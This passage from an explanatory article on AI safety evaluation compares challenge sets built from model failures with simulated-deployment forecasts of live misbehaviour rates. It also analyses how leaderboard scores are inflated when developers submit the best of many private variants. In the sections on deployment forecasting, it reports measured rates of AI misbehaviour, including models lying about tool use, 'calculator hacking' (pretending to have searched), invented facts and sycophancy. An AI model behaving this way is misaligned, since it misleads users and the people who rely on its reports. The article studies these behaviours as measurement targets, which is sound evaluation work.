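Evaluators can also select prompts with each model in turn, so that each is tested on the other's failures. In the opening example, each model fails on 33% of the other's failures, which correctly indicates that they fail equally often. If the new model had failed on 300 prompts, including 100 that the old model also failed, it would fail on 67% of the old model's failures, while the old model would fail on 33% of the new model's. The first rate is twice the second, matching the ratio of their overall failure rates, because both rates count the same 100 shared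 failures but divide them by the old model's 150 failures in the first and the new model's 300 in the second. This method requires both models to have been tested on the same pool of prompts.

Phang and colleagues suggest using several models as filters and combining their selections, but warn that this would cost much more and would still favour items on which people disagree.

Keeping a random subset alongside the challenge set gives a fair comparison and an estimate of how common failures are in the original pool, but both are imprecise. In 1,000 random prompts, each model in the example would fail on about 15, give or take 4, so an evaluator could easily miss one model failing 50% more often than the other.

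A developer can combine the challenge set with a random sample by weighting the prompts. Suppose the developer keeps all 150 prompts that the old model failed and a random tenth of the 9,850 that it passed, and counts each of the sampled prompts ten times. The new model fails on 50 of the 150 and on about 10 of the 985 others. Its estimated total is therefore 50 + 10 × 10 = 150 failures in 10,000, which is correct and takes 1,135 prompts to obtain.

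The estimate has a margin of about 30 failures either way, because each failure in the random part counts as ten. A purely random sample of 1,135 prompts would have a margin of about 34, so weighting narrows the margin only slightly here. It would help much more if the models shared 140 of their 150 failures, because the weighted estimate's margin would then be about 10.

This is the same inverse-probability weighting that researchers use on admissions records, and it fails under the same condition. If the developer keeps none of the prompts that the old model passed, no weights can recover the new model's 100 other failures. Burkert and colleagues published enough to calculate some weights for M-GATE, about 1.6 for a sentence that fooled two panel models and 1.05 for one that fooled four or five. But these would only recover results for the linguists' pool of candidate sentences, which they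 had written to fool language models.

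## Challenging prompts compared with deployed traffic

Even a well-weighted challenge set represents only the pool of prompts it came from, which may differ a lot from what users type. OpenAI can check how much this matters because it scores its models on a challenge set, forecasts their behaviour from a random sample of real conversations, and sees the live traffic after release.

### The Production Benchmarks

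OpenAI calls its challenge set the Production Benchmarks ("production" means live service). The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that recent models scored almost perfectly on the previous safety test, so that test no longer detected small changes. It describes the conversations in the new set as representative of live traffic, though harder than the old test. Later cards describe them as representative of challenging examples from live traffic, built around cases that existing models handled poorly. Those cards also warn that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

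The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 keeps this wording. It adds that the older models' scores are "intended to shed light on relative performance", and OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. But the selection can distort relative performance too, because prompts picked from one model's failures put that model at a disadvantage. The card doesn't say which models' failures the prompts came from. OpenAI still used challenging prompts in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra.

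The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, suggest that the disadvantage is milder than it would be if the preceding model had failed on every prompt. The table shows the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 90.1% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 93.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
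| Extremism | 94.3% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Hate | 100% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 84.6% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Gore | 81.2% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 87.2% | 93.9% | 92.2% |

The set probably mixes cases that various earlier models handled badly. If it contained only the June model's failures, that model's successor could hardly score lower than the June model. But the successor scores lower in six of the eight categories, although OpenAI considers only the differences in gore and sexual content statistically significant. The oldest of the three models passes every hate conversation, so those conversations don't appear to have been chosen from its failures.

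Some categories also seem to contain few conversations. The six models that OpenAI lists have only three different extremism scores: 90.6%, 92.5% and 94.3%. A set of 53 conversations would produce exactly these scores for 48, 49 and 50 acceptable answers. If the set is that size, the drop from the June model to GPT-5.6 Sol is a difference of two conversations.

Scores from different cards are not comparable either. OpenAI reported a score of 93.4% on violent illicit behaviour for GPT-5.5 Instant in that model's system card, but 91.3% in the August update. OpenAI says that its policies, graders and data change over time, and that older models' scores come from the latest versions of those models.

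### Replaying real conversations

The alternative is to sample conversations without regard to how any model handled them. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the current model's answer.
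2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

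Only one answer per conversation is new. In early tests, letting the conversation continue for several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so even a random sample did not cover all traffic.

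The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests in advance. They filed one version on 6 March 2026, around the time OpenAI released the model, and another on 20 April, after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April, so they made the forecasts without knowing the outcome, although the final ones came after release.

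### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

Nine of the 20 categories also had a Production Benchmarks score, so Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods on 27 changes, nine for each new model. They checked whether each method had correctly predicted the direction of each change in live traffic.

| Changes compared | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
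| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Only changes of at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

The last row is OpenAI's headline result. Concentrating on large changes is reasonable, since a developer has little reason to care whether harassment rose or fell by a few per cent. But 13 cases are few, and the simulation's lead comes from only five of them, two on violent wrongdoing and three on extremism.

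The extremism cases are weak evidence. None of the models failed on any challenging prompt about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change in all three comparisons, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three ties, the score would be 9 of 10 for the simulation and 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. The simulation's extremism forecasts also rest on very small numbers. It gave GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the same rate of 1.3 per 100,000 answers, which would be two or three cases in a sample of 200,000. The predicted direction depended on whether the simulated rate for the preceding model happened to be above or below this rate.

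In the one comparison with blind forecasts, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, both methods predicted 7 of the 9 changes correctly. The simulation was correct on all four large changes, and the other method on two. Overall, the results favour the simulation, but most of its lead would have disappeared if a handful of outcomes had been different.

### Predicting the rates themselves

A model's failure rate on a challenge set depends on how hard the prompts are, so it can't be used directly to forecast how often the model will misbehave in deployment. The figures for GPT-5.4 show how misleading that would be.

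| Category | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failure rate in live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |

Graphic violence is about 2.5 times as common as sexual content on the challenging prompts, but in live traffic sexual content is eight times as common as graphic violence. A developer who used the challenging prompts to decide which problem affects more users would wrongly choose graphic violence.

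To make the comparison fairer, Williams and colleagues converted the challenge scores into predicted live rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales to the challenge scores and live rates of the three earlier models, and used the line to predict GPT-5.4's live rate. They compared this prediction with a simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2.

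They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If a forecast gives misbehaviour a probability p, and it occurs K times in N answers, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower penalty is better. Each p-value below is the probability that chance alone would produce an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither forecast were better.

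| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Simulation against challenging prompts | Simulation against unchanged rates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 |
| 20 April, after changes to the simulation | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 |
| After correction of errors in the inputs | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 |

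The researchers made both corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a mistake in the converted challenge scores and made the challenging prompts look better. The other changed GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts from 74 per 100,000, a copying error, to 268. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues therefore say that the p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, although it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

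That result also depends heavily on the conversion. A line through three points gives unreliable forecasts, especially when a model never fails on the challenge set. GPT-5.4 had no failures on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 11.4. For extremism, it predicted 0.1, and the live rate was 4.6. These two categories account for about 59% of the simulation's net advantage. A larger challenge set, with enough failures in every category, might have predicted live rates considerably better.

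The harder forecast to beat was that rates would stay the same. The simulation was not significantly more accurate than this forecast, mainly because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. For example, the rate of lying about tools roughly tripled, from 65 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 to a live rate of 207 for GPT-5.4, and the simulation had predicted 198.

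The published correlation between forecast and live rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For the 20 categories in GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the reported rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. The typical error is more informative, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

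### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced the source of such errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. The simulated rates differed from the live rates, which means that the test environment differed from the live service in ways that affected behaviour. They calculate that without these differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Random sampling gives a representative mix of conversations, but a model's answers in testing can still differ from those it would give in use.

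This problem is most serious for agents, models that carry out tasks by running code or changing files. An unreleased agent can't safely repeat its tasks on live systems, so OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools' replies. In a test on internal coding tasks, a judging model was given one real and one simulated record and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulating model had access to the original code, past tool replies and read-only network services.

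OpenAI has since compared models on internal coding tasks. In its simulation of more than 54,000 of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show how Astra behaves for outside customers, whose tasks may be quite different from those of OpenAI's staff.

### Old public conversations

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Its contributors had shared their 2023 and 2024 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for free access. Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

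Estimates based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For the kinds of misbehaviour that graders judge partly from a model's private reasoning, hiding that reasoning raised the average error from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the increase was not statistically significant. An outside auditor could therefore use the method to find large problems, but would often pick the wrong model in a close comparison.

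### Whether selection explains the difference

Williams and colleagues compared two prompt sets that differ in selection on failure and in several other ways. The random samples were recent and contained hundreds of thousands of conversations, while the challenge set was older and probably much smaller. The same graders scored the simulated and live answers, so grading mistakes would tend to affect the forecast and the outcome alike. The random-sample method as a whole predicted live traffic somewhat better, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding selection.

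The WildChat result suggests that the age of the conversations matters. Those conversations were not selected for model failures, yet predictions based on them got only 63.9% of directions right. Predictions based on the challenging prompts got 16 of 27 right, or 59%. The two figures cover different categories and comparisons, so they aren't directly comparable, but the WildChat result shows that an unselected sample doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

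Selecting prompts that an older model failed makes newer models look better by comparison, so a set built this way should tend to predict improvements that don't occur. The challenge set's errors also don't fit this pattern. Excluding the three extremism ties, it got the direction of change wrong eight times. In five of these it predicted that the new model would be worse when it was better, and in three it made the opposite mistake. OpenAI had introduced the Production Benchmarks before GPT-5, so the original cases may have put all four models at a similar disadvantage. If so, comparisons among the four would show little of this bias, even if comparisons with still older models were biased.

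The models' ability to recognise tests can't easily explain the gap either. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from testing, it labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for several standard evaluations with artificial tasks. The Production Benchmarks are based on real conversations, so they should contain fewer of the clues that reveal artificial tests.

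A cleaner experiment would draw two sets of equal size from the same week's traffic, one at random and one from the current model's failures, and use the same graders on both. The difference between the forecasts from the two sets would come from how the sets were selected. OpenAI could run this with data it already has.

OpenAI also judged its own method. It chose the rival forecasts, built the graders and holds the private conversations, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main analysis. In its favour, the team registered the tests in advance and published corrections that weakened its result. Its forecasts for GPT-5.5 are harder to assess because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its simulation too much in the meantime to check them fairly against live traffic.

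### Fixed prompts that agreed with live traffic

Tests on selected prompts sometimes lead to the same conclusion as live traffic. The GPT-5 system card reports one example, for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI tested GPT-4o and the faster version of GPT-5 on fixed messages that resembled live traffic and could elicit a bad response. The sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the new model, a 64% drop. In early live experiments, OpenAI gave the new model to some users while others kept GPT-4o, and graded random samples of answers. Sycophancy was 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

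Sycophancy fell slightly less on the fixed prompts than in live use, whereas it should have fallen more if the prompts had made the new model look better than it was. This is more reassuring because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which could have taught the model to do well on the test without improving elsewhere. However, the percentages are not strictly comparable, since one is based on an average score and the others on how often the behaviour occurred. A reduction of around two-thirds is also easier to detect than the modest changes between most releases.

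The August update for GPT-5.6 includes conflicting results on self-harm. OpenAI had another model play a difficult user in long conversations on the subject, again built around cases that existing models handled poorly. The share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI says it will investigate the discrepancy. The model may have become worse only in rare conversations, which would hardly affect the rate for all users but could still matter a great deal to a few of them.

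### Failures too rare for a random sample

Random sampling is a poor way to study severe but very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in 10 million. A random sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one such case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about ten such cases daily.

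Comparing two models takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as the old one, an evaluator would need enough conversations for the old model to fail nearly 50 times. At one failure in 10 million, that means almost 500 million conversations per model. A challenge set can produce 50 failures with a few hundred prompts.

Williams and colleagues found no new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, so they ruled out new problems more common than about one in 35,000. Rarer problems could have gone unnoticed. Old conversations may also never trigger failures that depend on a new tool, since earlier users could not ask for it.

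As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest that future work sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a new model would produce 50 severe failures across 10 million conversations, and a simple filter marks 1% of the conversations as risky, including those with 45 of the failures. An evaluator who runs the model on all 100,000 marked conversations and on 100,000 random ones from the rest will find the 45, while a purely random sample of 200,000 would find one on average.

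The evaluator will probably see none of the remaining five failures, and finding none in 100,000 conversations is compatible with almost 300 in the other 9.9 million. The evaluator therefore gets a good count of failures in the risky conversations but only a loose upper limit for the rest. Still, if the filter uses only what users wrote, and not how any model answered, it does not favour one model in the way that a set of past failures can.

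### Reporting both

OpenAI's recent system cards report results from both a random sample and a challenge set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced this as a trial. It forecast 46.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 answers, a compliance rate of 99.9534%. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000 in live traffic. The forecast was too low, but far closer than GPT-5.4's raw failure rate of 21% on the challenging harassment prompts. Williams and colleagues also converted the challenge-set scores using earlier models' live rates, which gave an estimate of 47.6 per 100,000, about as accurate as the forecast.

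For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two methods revealed different problems. On the challenging prompts, the GPT-5.6 models performed about as well as earlier ones except on gore. The simulation showed no significant change in gore, but it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that bad responses on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. These results are compatible because a model can get worse at the hardest requests about gore without the overall rate changing much, if few users make such requests.

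Averaging the two results into one safety score would hide this difference. A more useful report would give each model's random-sample rate and number of failures. Next to these it would give the challenge-set rate, the number of prompts, and which models' failures supplied the prompts. A reader could then see, for instance, that a fall in extremism is a difference of two conversations.

The OpenAI card for GPT-5.6 also compares the new model's simulated rate with GPT-5.5's simulated rate, not its live rate. If the test environment makes both models seem 20% safer than they are, the ratio between them is still correct. The ratio is wrong if the environment affects one model more than the other, as it may when only the new model has learned to misuse a tool. Only a check against live traffic can reveal that, so a developer that updates its simulation should keep a working copy of the version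 used for the published forecast.

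## Audits of leaderboards where the best of many variants is submitted

A leaderboard entry may be the best of several variants that its developer tested privately. How much this raises the published score depends on the number of variants, the size of the test and how much the variants' errors overlap.

### The best of k variants

Suppose a developer tests k equally good variants, so that only luck separates their scores. Each score is the true pass rate p plus an error. On a test of n items, the standard deviation of that error, called the standard error, is

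s = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If all the variants answer the same items, they share part of the error. For example, an easy set of items raises every score. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two variants. The shared part of the error then has variance r × s², and each variant also has a separate part with variance (1 − r) × s². The shared part averages zero and moves all the scores together, so it has no influence on which variant wins. The winner is the variant with the luckiest separate part. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected overstatement in its score is

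inflation = s × m(k) × √(1 − r)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1.

On a 500-item test with a true pass rate of 80%, s is 1.8 percentage points. For 27 variants, m(k) is 2.00, so the published score is on average 3.6 points too high if the errors are independent, 2.6 points too high if their correlation is 0.46, and 1.0 point too high if it is 0.92. Yang and Chen measured both correlations in one family of models, under different assumptions about how the test items were drawn.

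| Variants tested | m(k) | Inflation, independent errors | Correlation 0.46 | Correlation 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The inflation in the best variant's score grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 27 variants to 100 adds only 0.9 points, even with independent errors, while making the test four times as long halves the inflation.

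The same arithmetic applies to safety pass rates. If a developer tests 27 variants on 500 harmful requests, and each has a true refusal rate of 80%, the winner's measured rate will be too high by the amounts in the table. Safety scores are often much closer to 100%, where the inflation is small in percentage points but large relative to the failure rate. Suppose each variant has a true failure rate of 2% and is tested on its own random sample of 500 requests. A typical variant fails 10 times, but the best of the 27 fails only about 4.3 times on average. The developer would publish a failure rate of about 0.9%, less than half the true rate.

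When the variants differ in true pass rate, part of the winner's lead is real. Let t be the standard deviation of the true pass rates and e the standard deviation of the variants' separate errors, which is s × √(1 − r). If both are normally distributed, the top scorer beats the family's average by m(k) × √(t² + e²), and luck accounts for a share e² / (t² + e²) of that lead. With t at 2 points and a correlation of 0.46, the best of 27 variants leads the average by about 4.8 points, of which 1.4 are luck. Luck adds 2.6 points when the variants are equally good, but it adds less here because true quality also affects which one wins.

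### Meta's 27 variants and LMArena's reply

Singh and colleagues counted 27 Llama 4 variants that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena, and argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that such testing distorts the ranking. In one of their simulations, a developer who tested 20 variants gained about 100 points on the Arena's rating scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, disputed that simulation in an unsigned note, *Feedback on Figure 7*.

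LMArena objected that the simulation drew ratings from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, a developer submitted identical models, and the gain was an order of magnitude smaller even with 50 submissions. LMArena added that each variant collects at least 3,000 votes.

The best-of-k formula supports LMArena's position on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points. The best of 20 identical variants would gain about 12 points, and the best of 50 about 14. Luck alone would produce a gain of 100 points from 20 variants only if each had received about 40 votes.

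A 12-point gain may not be negligible. It could move a model up several places when it first appears on the leaderboard, because four models stood within the 17-point gap between Singh and colleagues' two identical copies.

LMArena responds that a published model keeps receiving votes on new questions. These votes remove the inflation from selecting a lucky variant, but how quickly depends on whether the Arena also counts votes from before the release. If it pools 3,000 earlier votes with 27,000 later ones, a tenth of the inflation remains, or about 1 point. None remains if it counts only the later votes.

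LMArena also argued that the simulation had mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good answer for a buyer, but not for someone comparing developers' methods. A weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one because its developer had more attempts. If its best variant really is better than the stronger family's only entry, fresh votes will confirm its lead. LMArena's simulation didn't test this case because its variants were identical.

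The argument that fresh votes correct inflated scores also applies only where new votes or questions keep arriving. If a developer picks the best of 27 variants on a fixed set of 500 prompts and publishes its score, that score will stay inflated until someone tests the model on other prompts.

### Correcting the top score by resampling

For fixed benchmarks, Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from the published results. They need a table with one row for each task and one column for each model, and proceed in five steps:

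1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, allowing repeats. They set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
2. Rank all the models on these m tasks. Take the winner's score on them and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because luck has more influence in the smaller samples than on the full benchmark.
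5. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Each draw takes a task's results for all models together, so the samples preserve the correlations between the models' errors.

Drawing fewer than N tasks matters when the leading models are almost equal. Part of the gap between their published scores is luck, but drawing N tasks treats the whole gap as real and so underestimates the role of luck. In smaller samples, random variation is much larger than these gaps, so any of the leading models can score highest.

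Xu and colleagues applied the correction to 14 benchmarks and lowered the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The reduction was more than 1 point on seven benchmarks. The table shows five, including those with the largest and smallest corrections. The last column gives the number of models whose scores are not clearly distinguishable from the leader's.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Corrected score | Models in the leading group |
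|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2 Airline, customer service | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, programming | 300 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 of 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| WildBench, answers to real users | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |

Two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified in the February 2026 results. The best-of-k formula would give an inflation of about 4.9 points for 173 equally good systems with independent errors, but Xu and colleagues found only 0.9 points. Their figure is lower because most of the 173 systems were too weak to win by luck, and the strong ones tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

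The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers claim a record only if their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. That standard seems somewhat too strict, because the previous record, also a winning score, was probably inflated too. But the median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, which is weak evidence of progress even under a looser standard.

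Xu and colleagues checked the correction by running their split-half test 200 times on each benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Both figures apply to tests of half the usual length, where the inflation is about 1.4 times as large as on full-length tests.

The correction was less accurate on the shortest tests. For LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the winner's score on half the tasks was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed only 4.6. For Tau2 Airline, the winner's score was 4.4 points too high, and the correction removed 5.9.

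Xu and colleagues also simulated benchmarks in which they knew each model's true pass rate. The correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single winner's score (the root mean squared error) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the method corrects for average luck and a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than that. The method can also subtract too much from a leader that is far ahead. When two models' true pass rates were 10 points apart in one example, the real inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18.

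A longer test reduces the score inflation that comes from submitting the best of many variants. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to bring the expected inflation down to 1 point, about 2,500 for half a point and 63,000 for a tenth of a point.

None of these corrections accounts for hidden variants, because the method ranks only the models in the table. If each leader on SWE-bench Verified was the best of many private attempts, subtracting 0.9 points would probably not be enough.

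### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Yang and Chen calculate how many variants a developer could have tested before luck became a plausible explanation for its lead over a given rival. They don't estimate how many it actually tested.

Let z be the published lead divided by its standard error. With a single variant, a lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.64. With k hidden variants, the developer had k chances to get a lucky lead, so the threshold must be higher. These chances aren't independent, because the variants are related and because the developer compares each of them with the same rival. Let r be the correlation between the errors of two variants, and b the correlation between the errors of a variant and the rival. The correlation between two variants' leads over the rival is

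c = 1 − (1 − r) / (2(1 − b))

If all the variants are exactly as good as the rival, the probability that the best of them leads by at least z is

average over H of: 1 − Φ((z − √c × H) / √(1 − c))^k

H is the luck that all the leads share, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the probability that such a draw falls below x. For a fixed H, the leads are independent, so raising Φ to the power k gives the probability that all of them stay below z. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that at least one reaches z.

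The table shows the lead that a developer with 27 hidden variants would need, if b is 0.5.

| Correlation between variants' errors | Lead needed, in standard errors | Independent attempts with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

Twenty-seven related variants count as only 5 to 19 independent ones because they fail on mostly the same items and get similar scores, so testing another variant adds little chance of an unusually high score. If all 27 made identical errors, they would count as one.

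This calculation must use the lowest correlation between any two hidden variants, not the average. If a developer has 26 near-copies and one very different variant, the average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the developer a second real chance of a lucky score.

For any published lead, Yang and Chen can then plot a sensitivity curve of the largest number of hidden variants at which the lead still holds, given the correlation between variants. The top model on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs, they found that this lead would hold with up to 7 hidden variants at a correlation of 0.42, 8 at 0.56, 11 at 0.71 and 30 at 0.86. For it to hold with 27, the correlation would have to be at least 0.849. In 12 families of public models on the same leaderboard, the lowest correlation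 within a family ranged from 0.565 to 0.792. The lead would therefore be in doubt if the developer had tested 27 variants like those, although hidden variants may be more alike than public ones.

The correlation between versions of a model is hard to estimate because it can differ between individual questions and the score used for ranking. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 general knowledge questions (MMLU) and 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Across all the questions, the typical correlation between two versions was 0.89. But the ranking uses the average of the two test scores, and the shorter mathematics test accounts for 91% of the random variation in that average. The versions' errors were much less alike on the mathematics test, so the correlation that matters for the ranking was only 0.46.

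The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen assumed that chance had also determined which of MMLU's 57 subjects were on the test, because an unlucky choice of subjects affects all five versions in much the same way. A higher correlation reduces the inflation from selecting among such variants, but the new assumption also increases the standard error. MMLU's share of the random variation rises from 9% to 87%, while the amount contributed by the mathematics test stays the same. The standard error is therefore about 2.6 times as large, and multiplying it by √(1 − 0.92) gives almost the same inflation as before. The 1.0-point inflation calculated earlier for 27 variants applies only if the correlation is 0.92 and the standard error is still 1.8 points. An auditor who takes the correlation from one assumption and the standard error from the other will miscalculate the inflation.

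Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked model from another developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one variant, so hidden variants were not the main problem for most places on the leaderboard. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Leads were small partly because the leaderboard had 395 models, so neighbours were bound to have similar scores. Models far apart in the ranking could still be distinguishable.

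Two of the three significant leads lost significance when Yang and Chen assumed 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56. Their formula did not apply to the third lead, because the leading model's errors were too similar to its rival's, but that lead passed a stricter test that works for any correlation. On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every adjustment in their main comparison.

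A lead that clears the threshold shows only that at least one of the developer's variants beats the rival, but the threshold also gives a buyer some protection. If the assumptions hold and the standard error is known exactly, a developer has at most a 5% chance of publishing a variant that clears the threshold but is no better than the rival. The method assumes a fixed set of variants, so it doesn't cover a developer that kept creating new ones in response to earlier scores.

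### Split samples, shrinkage and inference on winners

A developer or leaderboard operator with access to every variant's results can correct for selection better than an outsider can. The simplest method is to choose the winner on half of the tasks and publish its score on the other half. If the split is random, selection doesn't bias the published score, however many variants there are. But the score is noisier and the choice less reliable, because each uses only half the data.

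Xu and colleagues tested a version that keeps the full-length score. They split the tasks in half 200 times and averaged the drop in the winner's score from one half to the other. They multiplied this average by √(1/2) to allow for the shorter tests, then subtracted the result from the winner's score on the full benchmark. In their simulation, this removed almost all of the average overstatement, but the size of the correction varied more than it did with resampling.

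| Correction | Average overstatement left, in points | Typical error in the winner's score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Resampling fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Split samples | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Shrinkage pulls every score towards the average of its group. In its simplest form,

corrected score = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

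In the earlier example where the 27 variants' true pass rates differ, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is 0.70, ignoring the error that all the variants share. Shrinkage would reduce the winner's expected lead over the family average from 4.8 points to 3.3, which removes exactly the part due to luck.

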